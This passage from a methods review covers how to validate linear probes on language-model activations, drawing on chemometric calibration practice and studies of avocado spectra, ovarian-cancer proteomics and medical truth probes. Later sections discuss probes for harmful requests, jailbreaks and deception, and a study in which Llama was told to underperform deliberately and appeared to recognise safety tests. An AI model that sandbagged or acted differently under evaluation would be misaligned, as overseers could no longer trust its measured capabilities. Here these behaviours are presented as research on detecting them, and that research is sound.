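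Dyck-2 is a better test because the directions were removed from earlier layers. Removing 100 of 128 directions is destructive even when they are random, so the fair comparison is removing 32. With 32 removed, the transformer and the two Mamba models lost 56% to 83%, compared with at most 4% when the directions were random. The evidence for LSTM and GRU is weaker, since they lost 28% and 14% when the directions were random.

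Few of these removals were complete by Jiang's own standard. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. On Parity, the LSTM lost nearly all its accuracy, while a new probe could still predict the label correctly 86% of the time. This loss shows that the LSTM relied on the removed directions, but not that the information was gone. For the pretrained models, the procedure reduced the probe to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

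Jiang concludes that removing a single direction is uninformative about necessity whether the loss is large or small. This is convincing for small losses. But a large loss does show that the network was using the removed direction, provided that removing random directions does not cause a similar loss. It does not show the stronger claim that the network would fail without the information. On Dyck-2, removing random directions did not cause such a loss, even when the activations varied about as much along them as along the probe's direction.

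### The layer where removal hurts most

On Dyck-2, the probe was most accurate at a later layer than the one where removing its direction did the most harm. In Pythia-160M, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, at 98.8%, while the loss from removal peaked at layer 7, at 30%. In Mamba-130M, the peaks were at layers 23 and 19. The probe was 99% accurate at layer 23, but removing its direction there caused a loss of less than 1%. Probe accuracy also peaked later than the loss in Pythia-410M. The losses varied widely across the four training runs, and on Parity and S₃ both peaks for Pythia-160M were at layer 11, so the mismatch is clear only on Dyck-2.

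Some apparent differences between layers came from how the best layer was chosen. On Dyck-2, probes reached 100% at two to four consecutive layers, so the layer picked as "best" changed from run to run. The small Mamba lost 12% to 14% at layer 2 and nothing at layer 3, so averaging over runs that picked different layers would have mixed these results. Jiang avoided this by choosing the earliest layer within half a point of the maximum.

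Standardising the activations can cause another error. To apply the probe's weights to the raw activations, the researcher has to divide each weight by its activation's standard deviation. This inflates the weights of neurons that barely vary, so the activations may barely vary along the resulting direction, leaving almost nothing to remove. For Mamba-130M on Parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so the loss of 0.02% was uninformative. The researcher must also alter exactly the activations that the probe was trained on, but some software returns Mamba's activations one step early, or Pythia's final ones after an extra normalisation.

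### The case for interventions and their faults

Despite these problems, interventions provide evidence that is not available from a probe's scores or weights. Linear probes identify highly selective units as the most important, but *Much Easier Said Than Done* notes that removing such units causes only small losses, and only in some cases. The study therefore removed whole groups of units from four image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet101. It found only a weak relationship between a unit's importance to the probes and its importance to the networks. Selectivity combined with average activity predicted the damage from removing a group better than selectivity alone did.

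Replacing activations can also reveal an effect when removing them shows none. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies activations from the first run into the second. Jiang copied the activations at one position in layer 22, the second-to-last layer of Mamba-130M, and restored 97.5% of the difference in the correct label's score on Parity and 98.4% on Dyck-2. The copied vector was therefore nearly sufficient to determine the answer, although on Parity no single direction had seemed to matter in any layer.

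But patching can change the output for the wrong reason. Jiang cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), who found that changing a subspace could alter the output as if a feature had changed, even though the effect ran through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. Steering can have the same problem, because an intervention that changes the output may not match anything the network does by itself. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that tracing where a fact affects the output does not predict which layer is best for editing that fact.

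Random directions are a useful control for both removal and steering because they show how much damage any intervention of that size would do. Sadeghi and Becker steered their models towards answering "I don't know" on questions about obscure facts. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering along Δμ turned an extra 18% to 44% into abstentions, compared with 1% to 9% for a random direction with the same side effect. Among wrong answers that the models repeated consistently, Δμ added only 2% to 5%. The random-direction results show that some of the first effect was not specific to Δμ, since steering in almost any direction turned some of the uncertain answers into abstentions.

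Even when complete, iterative nullspace projection removes only the information that a linear probe can read. Later layers are nonlinear and might recover the property from what remains. Jiang cites an attempt by Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) to block nonlinear readouts as well, in which protection against one kind of nonlinear classifier did not extend to another. If a network still works after the removal, the researcher therefore cannot tell whether it never needed the property or was using it in a form that the probe could not detect.

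## Testing the finished probe on independently collected data

Every check so far has used the same 100 statements. One researcher wrote them, probably within a few days and with a fixed idea of what a test statement looks like, so even the statements in the outer folds of double cross-validation reflect that researcher's habits. External validation means testing the finished, unaltered probe on data collected separately from the data used to build it.

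In the strict form of this test, the researcher fixes everything before looking at the new data, including the layer, the token position, the weights, the threshold, and the means and standard deviations used to standardise the activations. Recomputing the means on the new statements shifts every score. If 90% of the new statements are true, it pulls their average score down to the threshold, and the probe then labels many true statements false. A researcher who sees the result, moves the threshold and reports the better figure has used the test data as validation data and needs another test set.

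Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who compared several kinds of probe at Google DeepMind in 2025, distinguish three things a probe can learn: noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is specific to the training examples, so it can be detected with held-out data from the same source. Detecting a spurious correlation requires data from a different source, because the correlation holds throughout the original source but fails elsewhere.

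### High cross-validation scores and poor predictions

Researchers who model drug activity often judge a model by q², the leave-one-out version of R²:

q² = 1 − Σᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ŷᵢ is the prediction for compound i from a model fitted without it, and ȳ is the average activity. Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting the average gives about 0. In *Beware of q2!*, Golbraikh and Tropsha (2002) studied models that predict a compound's activity from its most similar neighbours, and found no correlation between q² and accuracy on the test compounds in any of several data sets. Many researchers had taken a q² above 0.5 as proof that a model predicts well. Golbraikh and Tropsha conclude that a high q² is necessary but not sufficient, and that external validation is the only way to establish a reliable model.

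Kubinyi (2004), in *Validation and Predictivity of QSAR Models*, shows how large the gap can be. The data set has 31 compounds and 53 descriptors, which allow the 317,682 equations mentioned earlier. In each of 1,000 trials, Kubinyi drew 21 training compounds at random, chose the equation that fit them best and used it to predict the other ten. About 75% of the chosen equations had a q² above 0.6, but only 1.6% reached an r² of 0.6 on the test compounds, and more than half did worse than predicting the average. The paper also reports that 56 of the 1,000 equations exceeded 0.6 on both measures, which contradicts the 1.6%, though 5.6% is also low.

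The test compounds in this experiment were random members of the same set, so most of the failure must come from selection bias and small samples. Double cross-validation would have exposed much of it, but a separate test set also protects against choices that the analyst has forgotten or never thought of as choices. A permutation test would not have been enough, because a relationship can be real and still be too poorly estimated to predict with. The best equation for all 31 compounds passes this test, with an F value (a measure of fit) of 23.3, when only 1% of full searches on shuffled activities exceeded 16.0.

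Westad and Marini call a representative independent test set of sufficient size the most conservative form of validation, and cross-validation the second best. They quote the objection that cross-validation needs the training and test samples at the same time, whereas in industry the model is built before the new samples arrive. However, they suggest cross-validation when there are fewer than about 40 samples, because a small test set can give a worse estimate. Kubinyi gives an example with 31 steroids and a model that uses a single descriptor. One choice of ten test compounds gave a q² of 0.73 and a test r² of 0.48, while another gave a q² of 0.45 and a test r² of 0.91. These values depended heavily on whether one unusual steroid was in the training set or the test set.

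"The only way" may also be too strong. In the oat-flour experiment, cross-validation across years gave an error estimate close to the actual error on the next harvest, which was possible because the calibration data already contained two harvests.

### Avocados from another season

Wedding (2018), in *The Non-Invasive Assessment of Avocado Maturity and Quality*, tested calibration models on new harvests directly. The models predict an avocado's dry matter, a measure of maturity, from the near-infrared spectrum of the whole fruit. All 925 avocados came from one farm in Queensland, in 2006, 2007 and 2008, and each fruit supplied two spectra. The table gives the RMSEP in percentage points of dry matter:

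| Seasons used to build the model | 2006 fruit | 2007 fruit | 2008 fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1.47 | 2.84 | 5.00 |
| 2007 | 2.63 | 1.29 | 3.32 |
| 2008 | 3.28 | 2.71 | 1.49 |
| The two other seasons | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.45 |

*Effects of seasonal variability on FT-NIR prediction of dry matter content* (Wedding, Wright and colleagues, 2013) reports errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points when the test fruit came from the same season as the calibration fruit, and 2.6 to 5.0 when it came from another season. The 2008 model had an error of 3.28 on the 2006 fruit, whose dry matter had a standard deviation of 3.4, so it was hardly more accurate than predicting the 2006 average for every fruit. Building the model on two seasons reduced the error on the third to between 2.2 and 2.5. A model built on all three seasons had an error of 1.43, but its test fruit came from those same seasons, so this figure doesn't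 show how accurate the model would be in a fourth.

The worst result, 5.00, came mostly from a uniform offset, as the 2006 model overestimated the 2008 fruit by 4.43 points on average. Since the squared error is roughly the squared offset plus the squared scatter around it, the scatter was only √(5.00² − 4.43²), or 2.3 points. The model could still tell drier from wetter fruit in 2008. But growers are advised to pick at 23% dry matter or more, and with this offset the model would estimate about 24% for a fruit at 20%.

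Within-season errors were also a poor guide to which version of a model would work better in other seasons. Wedding built a second set of models using only wavelengths below 1,100 nm. For 2007 fruit, this restriction raised the within-season error slightly, from 1.29 to 1.54. But when the 2007 models were applied to 2006 fruit, the restricted model had an error of 8.99, against 2.63 for the model with all wavelengths. On 2008 fruit, the restricted 2006 model had a lower error than the 2006 model with all wavelengths, 2.76 against 5.00.

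Other fruit studies report smaller losses in accuracy. *Quantification of Dry Matter Content in Hass Avocado by Near-Infrared Spectroscopy (NIRS)* reported a cross-validation error of 1.15 points and an error of 1.62 on 180 avocados from a new orchard. However, the study corrected the predictions for offset and slope, so it did not test an unaltered model. In *Achieving robustness across season, location and cultivar for a NIRS model*, Anderson, Walsh and colleagues (2020) reserved the last of four mango seasons as a test set. Their general PLS model had an error of 1.01 points on it, and separate models for each cultivar or ripeness stage had an error of 0.88. Their calibration data were much more varied than Wedding's, with 4,675 samples in total from ten cultivars and two regions.

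### The ovarian-cancer spectra of 2002

In 2002 Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that a pattern in blood serum could reveal ovarian cancer, even at an early stage. They used mass spectra, which record how many ions a sample produces at each mass-to-charge ratio. An algorithm searched 15,154 ratios for a small set that separated 50 women with cancer from 50 healthy women. On the other half of the data, the classifier correctly classified all 50 women with cancer and 47 of 50 healthy women. It classed all 16 samples from women with benign disease as neither cancerous nor healthy.

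In *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004) compared these spectra with two later data sets from the same group. The second set contained the same serum samples on a different type of chip, and the third contained new samples on that second type. The five ratios the original group had reported for the second set did not separate cancer from normal samples in the third. One ratio alone classified 238 of the 253 samples in the third set correctly, but it gave no clear separation in the second set, where the spectra had a valley at that position instead of a peak.

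The re-analysis also found likely reasons. In the first set, the benign samples looked like spectra from the second experiment, which suggests the laboratory had changed its procedure partway through. The classifier's perfect score on benign disease may therefore reflect that change. In the third set, even regions of the spectrum that contain only noise separated cancer from normal samples, so someone had probably processed the two groups differently. The mass scales of the second and third sets also disagreed by more than 1%, although the stated accuracy was 0.1%.

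A random split could not reveal any of this, because both halves contained the same artefacts. The comparison was still imperfect because Baggerly and colleagues could not rerun the original classifier on the first set. The published spectra of the first two sets had already undergone an irreversible baseline correction. Correcting for the shift in mass did not make the patterns work. Others disputed the evidence of bias, and Baggerly, Coombes and Morris replied in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* (2007).

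### Medical truth probes on other styles, specialties and exams

The medical study by Mishra and colleagues is useful here because it changes one thing at a time. The textbook-style questions that trained its main probes came from MedQA, a collection of US medical exam questions. MMLU-medical and MedMCQA are other exam collections, the latter from India. The AUROCs below are averages over four language models:

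| What changes | Data like the training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Medical specialty (seven for training, eight others for testing) | 0.784 | 0.753 |
| Writing style (average of three) | 0.780 | 0.685 |
| Exam collection: MMLU-medical | 0.772 | 0.653 |
| Exam collection: MedMCQA | 0.776 | 0.561 |

The two exam tests come closest to strict external validation, because Mishra and colleagues kept the weights and the layer from MedQA. They had picked that layer using the MedQA test questions, so the MedQA figures are slightly too high and the drops in performance on the two exams are slightly overstated. Only the writing-style result would fall further if the layer were chosen in advance, as described earlier.

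Mishra and colleagues conclude by elimination that the probe did much worse on MedMCQA than on MMLU-medical because of how MedMCQA's items are built, most plausibly its wrong answers. When they had a language model expand 100 short MedMCQA questions into longer case descriptions and left the answers alone, the AUROC was 0.559, so the format of the questions is not the reason. When the language model rewrote the answers as well, the AUROC rose to 0.727.

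Answer length is another possible explanation. The language model that rewrote the training questions tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. A classifier that only counts words has an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten MedQA questions, depending on the style, but only 0.52 on the original MedMCQA items. A probe that had learned to use length would therefore lose that advantage on the original items and regain it on the rewritten ones.

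Length cannot be the whole explanation, at least for the larger models. Mishra and colleagues also tested the probes on 84 questions that patients had posted online, with pairs of right and wrong answers that hardly differed in length. The AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller Gemma models. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the layer that scored best on the new questions.

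On clinical notes, the most unusual style, a mass-mean probe's AUROC was on average 0.07 higher than that of logistic regression at the same layers, although it was about 0.02 lower on textbook questions. As with the avocado wavelengths, a researcher who chose by performance on the familiar data would have picked the version that generalized worse.

### Probes for harmful requests and deception

Smith and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect users who want help with something harmful. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection for safety tests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The new data came from other sources and included harmless prompts that look dangerous. A linear probe on the full activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the 4,046 training examples, 1.0 on 1,014 held-out examples and 0.999 on 3,850 new ones.

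This is far better than the medical probes did, but the test does not isolate a natural change of source. Both sets also contained jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and the new set used different ones. The team had also cleaned the data first. Before the cleaning, for example, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have used the question marks. The team expects the probe would have transferred less well without this cleaning. In both sets, some harmful prompts came from collections written for safety tests, so they may still share a recognisable style. To partly guard against this, the researchers turned some harmful texts into harmless requests, such as asking how many words the text contains.

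Their comparison with sparse autoencoders shows how little can be learned from a held-out set from the same source. They had expected a probe on a few autoencoder features to ignore spurious correlations and transfer better. One feature was too few to fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fit it and did nearly perfectly on held-out data, but they did distinctly worse than the full probe on the new set. In another test, training a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations lowered AUROC by 0.002 on held-out data and by 0.048 on the new data.

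For deception, Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which linear probes also beat probes on sparse-autoencoder features. Jayabahu's probe for instructed deception did worse even on new episodes and wordings. Results for truth probes also depend on their training data. Mishra and colleagues cite Orgad and colleagues (2025), whose probes transferred only between tasks that require similar skills. They also cite Obeso and colleagues (2026), who found that probes trained on long answers worked on short ones, but not vice versa.

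Smith and colleagues think that linear probes could already monitor the most capable models with little compute. Mishra and colleagues advise against using a medical probe on a new collection of questions without retraining it. These views are compatible if whoever deploys a probe first tests it on a sample of the inputs it will process.

### Why a threshold can fail while the AUROC holds

AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks inputs. Suppose a new writing style adds the same vector δ to the activations of every input. Every score then changes by w·δ, where w is the probe's weight vector. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the threshold is now in the wrong place.

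A detector's scores might average 0 for ordinary inputs and 4 for real cases, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Its AUROC would be 0.998, and a threshold of 2.33 would flag 1% of ordinary inputs and 95% of real cases. If the new style raises all scores by 1, the detector flags 9% of ordinary inputs. If the new style lowers them by 1, the detector flags almost no ordinary inputs but only 75% of real cases.

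In the medical study, the best cutoff on the probe's 0-to-1 output for Llama-3-8B was 0.64 for textbook questions, 0.97 for patient style, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial style. The problem is somewhat smaller than these differences make it look, because each style had its own best layer, so the cutoffs may belong to different probes. Many outputs were also close to 0 or 1, where moving the cutoff a long way can change few decisions. With the cutoff kept at 0.5, Llama's probes were between 2.5 and 5.5 points less accurate than with the best cutoff.

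Probes on other models failed more seriously. The reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that the Gemma-3-4B probe, with a cutoff of 0.5, accepted 66 of 100 correct answers in textbook style but only 11 of 100 in clinical notes. Moving the cutoff would have raised accuracy on the notes from 53.5% to 61.5%, but the cutoff was not the only problem, since AUROC had also fallen from 0.768 to 0.613.

The outputs were also unreliable as probabilities. The average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers was 34 percentage points. Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted logistic curve, reduced this gap to 13.5 points. Fitting the curve requires labelled examples, and it cannot improve the AUROC because it preserves the ranking of the scores.

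### False alarms among 100,000 inputs

Even a threshold that works as intended may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the researcher uses the detector above on 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are real cases. It catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the other 99,900. That adds about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is genuine. If the new style raises all scores by 1, false alarms increase to about 9,200.

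If the researcher raised the threshold to 3.1, the detector would produce about 97 false alarms and still catch 82 real cases. But this calculation assumes that scores follow a normal distribution far out in the tail, where a small test set has hardly any inputs. As a rule of thumb, if none of n ordinary inputs sets off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 independent ordinary inputs with no alarms. With 50 ordinary inputs and no alarms, the rate could still be as high as about 6%.

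The test set should therefore contain many ordinary inputs of the kind the probe will be used on. These are usually easy to collect, and when the property is rare, most of them don't need careful labelling. Inputs that have the property are harder to find, but fewer are needed, because an error of a few percentage points in the share of them that the probe detects matters less than an error of one point in the false-alarm rate.

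### Recognising unfamiliar activations

A probe gives every input a score, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. In chemometrics, the applicability domain is the range of inputs for which the calibration data justify a prediction. To check whether a new spectrum falls inside it, chemists describe the calibration data with a few principal components and compute two distances.

Let x̄ be the average training vector and pₐ the direction of component a, scaled to length 1. A new vector x has the score tₐ = (x − x̄)·pₐ on that component, and sₐ is the standard deviation of the training scores. With A components,

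T² = Σₐ tₐ² / sₐ²

Q = ‖x − x̄ − Σₐ tₐpₐ‖²

Hotelling's T² measures how far the input lies from the centre within the space of the components, and the Q residual measures how far it lies outside that space.

For example, suppose there are three activations and one component, with p = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and s = 2. An input that differs from the average by (6, 8, 0) has t = 10, so T² = 25 and Q = 0. It varies in the same way as the training data but by much more, as a statement ten times the usual length might. An input that differs from the average by (0.6, 0.8, 5) has T² = 0.25 and Q = 25. It also varies in a way the training data don't, as a statement in another language might.

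For T², there is a standard 95% limit for new inputs:

A(n² − 1) / [n(n − A)] × F

Here n is the number of training statements and F is the 95% point of the F distribution with A and n − A degrees of freedom. With 100 statements and ten components, the limit is about 21.5. The formula assumes independent, normally distributed data, so it is only approximate for statements that share topics.

Setting a limit for Q takes more care with activations. With 99 components, the 100 training statements would have a Q of zero, and almost any new statement would exceed a limit based on them. Even with ten components, the training statements have unusually low Q values because the components were fitted to them. The researcher can avoid this by leaving out one topic at a time, computing the components from the other nine, and recording Q for the statements left out. The 95th percentile of these values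 is a more realistic limit.

A probe can still be right when either statistic raises an alarm. In the second example above, the unfamiliar variation affects only the third activation, so it would not change the score of a probe whose weight there is zero. Nearly all the 2008 oat flours exceeded the T² limit, but the probe's error on them was close to the estimate from across-year cross-validation. In the medical study, the probes for the larger models still worked on the patients' own questions, even though these were further from the training texts than either exam collection on every surface measure.

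Missed failures are a greater worry. Wedding plotted the avocado spectra on their first three components and saw no clear separation between the seasons, even though models trained on one season failed on another. A small shift in the activations along the probe's weights can make a threshold inaccurate without making the activations look unusual. Neither statistic uses labels, so neither can detect that the relation between activations and truth has reversed, as it apparently did for the probe that scored 7% on "smaller than" statements.

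Tracking the probe's own scores therefore helps as well. The Gemma-3-4B probe accepted 93 of 200 answers in textbook style but 15 of 200 in clinical notes. Anyone who knew that about half the answers were correct in both cases could have spotted the problem without labeling any answers. In practice the share of real cases may change too, so a jump in the share of alarms is a reason to label some new inputs before moving the threshold.

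### Updating a model with few new measurements

Chemists expect a calibration model to need maintenance. The simplest repair is to measure a few new samples and subtract the model's average error on them from later predictions. For the 2006 avocado model on 2008 fruit, this would have reduced the error from 5.0 to about 2.3 points. Adding new samples to the calibration set can correct more than a constant offset. *Robustness of Tomato Quality Evaluation Using a Portable Vis-SWNIRS* imitates commercial practice by predicting the dry matter of each new batch of tomatoes and then adding the batch to the calibration set. The error was 0.86 points when a model built on one batch predicted fruit from a later week, and 0.5 when a model built on four batches predicted the fifth.

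Mishra and colleagues did something similar in the medical study, training a probe on the same number of questions divided among all four writing styles. At the layer that was best for textbook questions, this raised the AUROC on the three other styles by 0.061 on average and lowered it by at most 0.033 on textbook questions. When the best layer was chosen separately for each style, the gain was only about 0.03. Some of the benefit of mixed training therefore seems to come from making a fixed layer work for more styles.

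Gessell and Small (2026), in *Calibration Strategy for Noninvasive Glucose Measurements Based on Near-Infrared Spectroscopy*, found a way to update a glucose model with little effort from the patient. They worked with laboratory samples that imitate biological material. After the initial calibration, each update used only four samples, all with the same glucose concentration. Differences among these samples cannot come from glucose, so they show which variation the model should ignore. A patient could provide such samples in the morning after fasting overnight.

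With these updates, the standard error stayed between 0.13 and 0.22 millimoles per litre for 281 days, over a range of 1 to 20 millimoles per litre. On average, it was 90% lower than with the original model. Part of this improvement came from first removing variation unrelated to glucose from the spectra, which lowered the error by 29% compared with updating alone. The samples were artificial, and human skin is likely to add changes that they did not have.

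A prober could use the same idea when a new style of text appears. The researcher would write several versions of each statement in the new style without changing whether it is true, and collect the differences between their activations. With the main patterns among these differences as the columns of D, the updated weights are

w_new = [I − D(D′D)⁻¹D′] w

The probe then ignores those differences. Projecting out the differences between the old and new styles would also remove the offset w·δ. This requires no new facts or labels, only confidence that the rewritten statements have kept their truth values. But if truth and style overlap in the activations, the projection also removes some of the truth signal, so the updated probe needs a fresh test.

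### When the network itself changes

Calibration transfer adapts a model from one instrument to another. The chemist measures the same samples on both and looks for a matrix F that converts the new spectra X₂ into the old ones X₁, so that X₂F ≈ X₁. The old weights b then become Fb on the new instrument. This works because both instruments measure the same wavelengths, and usually each new reading depends on only a few neighbouring old ones.

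Replacing the network is a bigger change, because individual activations have no counterparts in the new network, which may have a different number of them. The researcher can run the same texts through both networks and fit a matrix that maps one set of activations to the other, but with 4,096 activations in each network, that matrix has 16.8 million entries. It is easier to fit a new probe that predicts only the old probe's score from the new activations, which takes 4,096 weights and a constant. The texts need no labels, so the researcher can use tens of thousands of them. However, the new probe will reproduce the old one's mistakes, including any reliance on text length.

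If the labelled statements still exist, retraining the probe on the new network is usually better. Researchers can run the old statements through the new network in minutes, whereas chemists cannot rescan avocados from 2006. The retrained probe needs a new threshold and a new external validation. The new network may represent a correlate of the label more strongly than the old one did, and the probe could then rely on it more.

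Fine-tuning is harder to handle because the old probe still runs and may still seem to work. Each activation keeps its position, but further training can shift its value or change what it responds to. The researcher can use a fixed set of labelled statements as a reference sample, running it again after every change to the network and comparing both the AUROC and the average score in each class with the earlier results. Small differences may come from the hardware, since Mishra and colleagues warn that extracting activations on different hardware reproduces their AUROCs only to within about 0.02.

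If a probe detects a model's own behaviour, the researcher has to collect new examples of that behaviour from the new network, rather than reuse old statements, before retraining or testing the probe. Suppose a deception probe was trained on transcripts in which the old network lied. When the new network reads them, it is processing text that another model wrote, and its activations may not resemble those it has when it lies itself.

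## Which safeguards published probing studies use and omit

The table below shows which safeguards twelve recent papers used. Each was published between July 2025 and November 2026, trained linear probes on a language model's activations and explained how. The sample is not random. Seven of the papers have already served as examples of a safeguard or of what goes wrong without one, so the work in this sample is probably more careful than most. Twelve papers chosen this way can show patterns, but they can't show how common a practice is.

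Among the other five papers, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that Llama-3.3-70B can tell a test from real use. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) predicts how complex a text is. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts, before a model answers, whether it will succeed. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), the probe has to identify which of nine sentences the researchers injected into the activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) probes the activations just before a model's first word.

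In the table, a dash means the researchers did not mention the safeguard when describing how they trained and scored the probe. They may still have used it, or described it elsewhere in the paper. "No" means they described doing something else. A correction over layers is "not needed" if the researchers fixed the layer by a rule or scored only the selected probe on the test set.

| Paper | Grouped split | Choices made without the test data | Full rerun on shuffled labels or noise | Correction over layers | Structured or text-only control | Frozen test on other data | Applicability domain | Intervention | Uncertainty |
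|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | – | no | no | – | yes | yes | – | yes | partly |
| Yao and colleagues | – | partly | – | – | partly | – | – | – | partly |
| *LLMs Encode Their Failures* | – | yes | – | not needed | – | – | – | – | – |
| *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* | yes | partly | – | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* | no | partly | – | – | – | – | – | – | partly |
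| Mehrafarin and Konstas | yes | yes | partly | not needed | yes | yes | – | yes | partly |
| Mishra and colleagues | yes | no | partly | partly | yes | yes | partly | – | yes |
| Jia and Mu | yes | – | – | – | partly | – | – | yes | partly |
| Braun | – | yes | partly | yes | yes | – | partly | – | yes |
| Hai and Li | yes | – | yes | partly | partly | – | – | – | yes |
| Jiang | – | partly | – | – | yes | – | – | yes | partly |
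| Jalal-Kamali | – | yes | yes | – | yes | partly | – | yes | partly |

### Controls and interventions are common

Nine of the twelve papers have at least a partial control for correlates. Nguyen and colleagues compared their main probe, which had an AUROC of 0.816, with classifiers that used only prompt length (0.584) or the number of special characters (0.598). One of Jiang's tasks, the nesting depth of brackets, is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, so a probe can predict it from running token counts. A follow-up experiment therefore probed which brackets were open, at positions where the counts were uninformative. Outside the sample, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used three baselines: token counts, the activations of the untrained network, and a table of random numbers of the same size as the activations.

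Half of the papers intervened on the network, and Jalal-Kamali got the clearest result. Adding a direction associated with not answering raised the rate of not answering from 0% to 86%, and removing the direction cut the natural rate by more than half. Adding a random direction of the same length had no effect. A second set of requests gave a similar direction, which had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the original direction.

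Other interventions failed even though the probes worked. Jia and Mu steered 11,556 continuations along a single probe direction without changing how the model dealt with errors in its reasoning. Steering along eight directions changed about 25% of the cases in which the model followed an error. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), linear probes decoded the carried digits in written arithmetic, but steering along the probes' directions did not change the carries correctly.

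Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to underperform on purpose, which lowered its accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%, and then tried to restore its performance. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about real-world deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Suppressors do not explain this failure, because the probes' directions were differences of class means. The steering may have been too weak, because the researchers normalised the directions and added at most one unit of them, which could be very little compared with the length of a 70-billion-parameter model's activation vectors.

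### Reruns and external tests are rare

Only Jalal-Kamali and Hai and Li repeated their full procedure many times on data without a signal. Others shuffled the labels without repeating the full procedure many times. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), for example, refits its probe to shuffled labels but reuses the number of principal components and the penalty from the main experiments. If the researchers tuned those settings on the real labels, the probes fitted to shuffled labels would be at a disadvantage, although this would matter little if the score on the real labels were far above chance.

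Researchers choose layers in very different ways. Nguyen and colleagues trained a probe on each of 80 layers for each of six training sets, 480 probes in all. They kept the best layer for each training set and reported its score on the same data they had used to choose it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* also searched all layers and several token positions, but scored only the selected probe on the test set, and only once. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, avoids the search by always using six layers at fixed fractions of the network's depth. *Learning to Read Out* picked its best readouts after scoring all items, but labels the result an upper envelope.

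Three papers tested frozen probes on other data. In Mehrafarin and Konstas' study, probes trained on one task scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 task pairs for both models. No paper checked whether new activations lay within the range of the training activations. Mishra and colleagues compared the texts instead, and Braun's protocol gives no verdict if the two sets of texts differ too much.

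*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) shows how testing on several datasets can prevent a serious overstatement of a probe's performance. Its probes predict whether a specially trained model will emit a particular marker. One direction, transferred from other data, had an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median across four benchmarks was 0.485. The best of the ten probes had a median of 0.661, and its confidence interval included chance on two benchmarks.

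### Omissions that could change a conclusion

Some omissions are harmless. Jalal-Kamali did not correct for testing multiple layers, but this did not undermine the main result. Selecting among 80 layers also cannot explain Nguyen and colleagues' AUROC of 0.816. The best of 80 independent chance scores lies about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so chance would typically produce a best AUROC of 0.8 only if the test set had about two dozen prompts. Their p-value of less than 0.0001 against a random direction implies a larger test set.

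Nguyen and colleagues' claim about location is less secure. They conclude that the network encodes the difference between tests and real use most distinctly around layers 23 and 24. Four of the six selected probes come from these layers, while one from layer 71 scored only 0.642. But the layer 71 probe had a different training set, for which layer 71 was the best of all 80 layers. If anything, this counts against the claim. Plotting the scores at every layer for each training set would be a fairer comparison.

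An applicability check could matter even more for the researchers' conclusion about safety tests. With a threshold fixed on other data, the probe classified as tests 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading data set, 94% in one about deliberate underperformance and 37% in one about lying. The researchers suggest that such tests already look artificial to the model. However, a format shared by all the insider-trading prompts could shift every score past the threshold, whether or not the model recognised a test. Real conversations in that format would make a better control than the ordinary Alpaca instructions used, which do not share it.

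*LUMOS* (2026) properly chooses its layer on development data. It trains a probe to tell correct from incorrect answers, but measures the model's knowledge by the probe's average output on the correct answers alone. A probe that scored every answer 1 would get a perfect result, and a change to the model that raised all the scores would look like a gain in knowledge. Reporting the average for incorrect answers as well would reveal this.

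*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) is a third example, this time of a problem with how the data are split. It has language models read sequences from a random process with hidden states, and trains probes to predict the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. Each probe is trained on a random 20% of the token positions and tested on the rest, so most test positions have a training position close by. The study compares the scores with those for shuffled and random targets, but, as with the glucose models, this comparison cannot show whether the probe benefits from the similarity of neighbouring positions. This benefit may be small if the process changes state quickly. Testing the probe on whole new sequences would show whether its score depends on it.

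### What standards require of chemists

Chemists have formal standards for such models. ASTM E1655, ASTM International's standard practice for infrared calibration, sets minimum sample sizes. A model with k components fitted to centred data needs at least 6(k + 1) calibration samples, and never fewer than 24. Validation requires at least 4k further samples, and never fewer than 20. Under the standard, the laboratory also tests for bias and flags new samples that lie outside the range of the calibration spectra.

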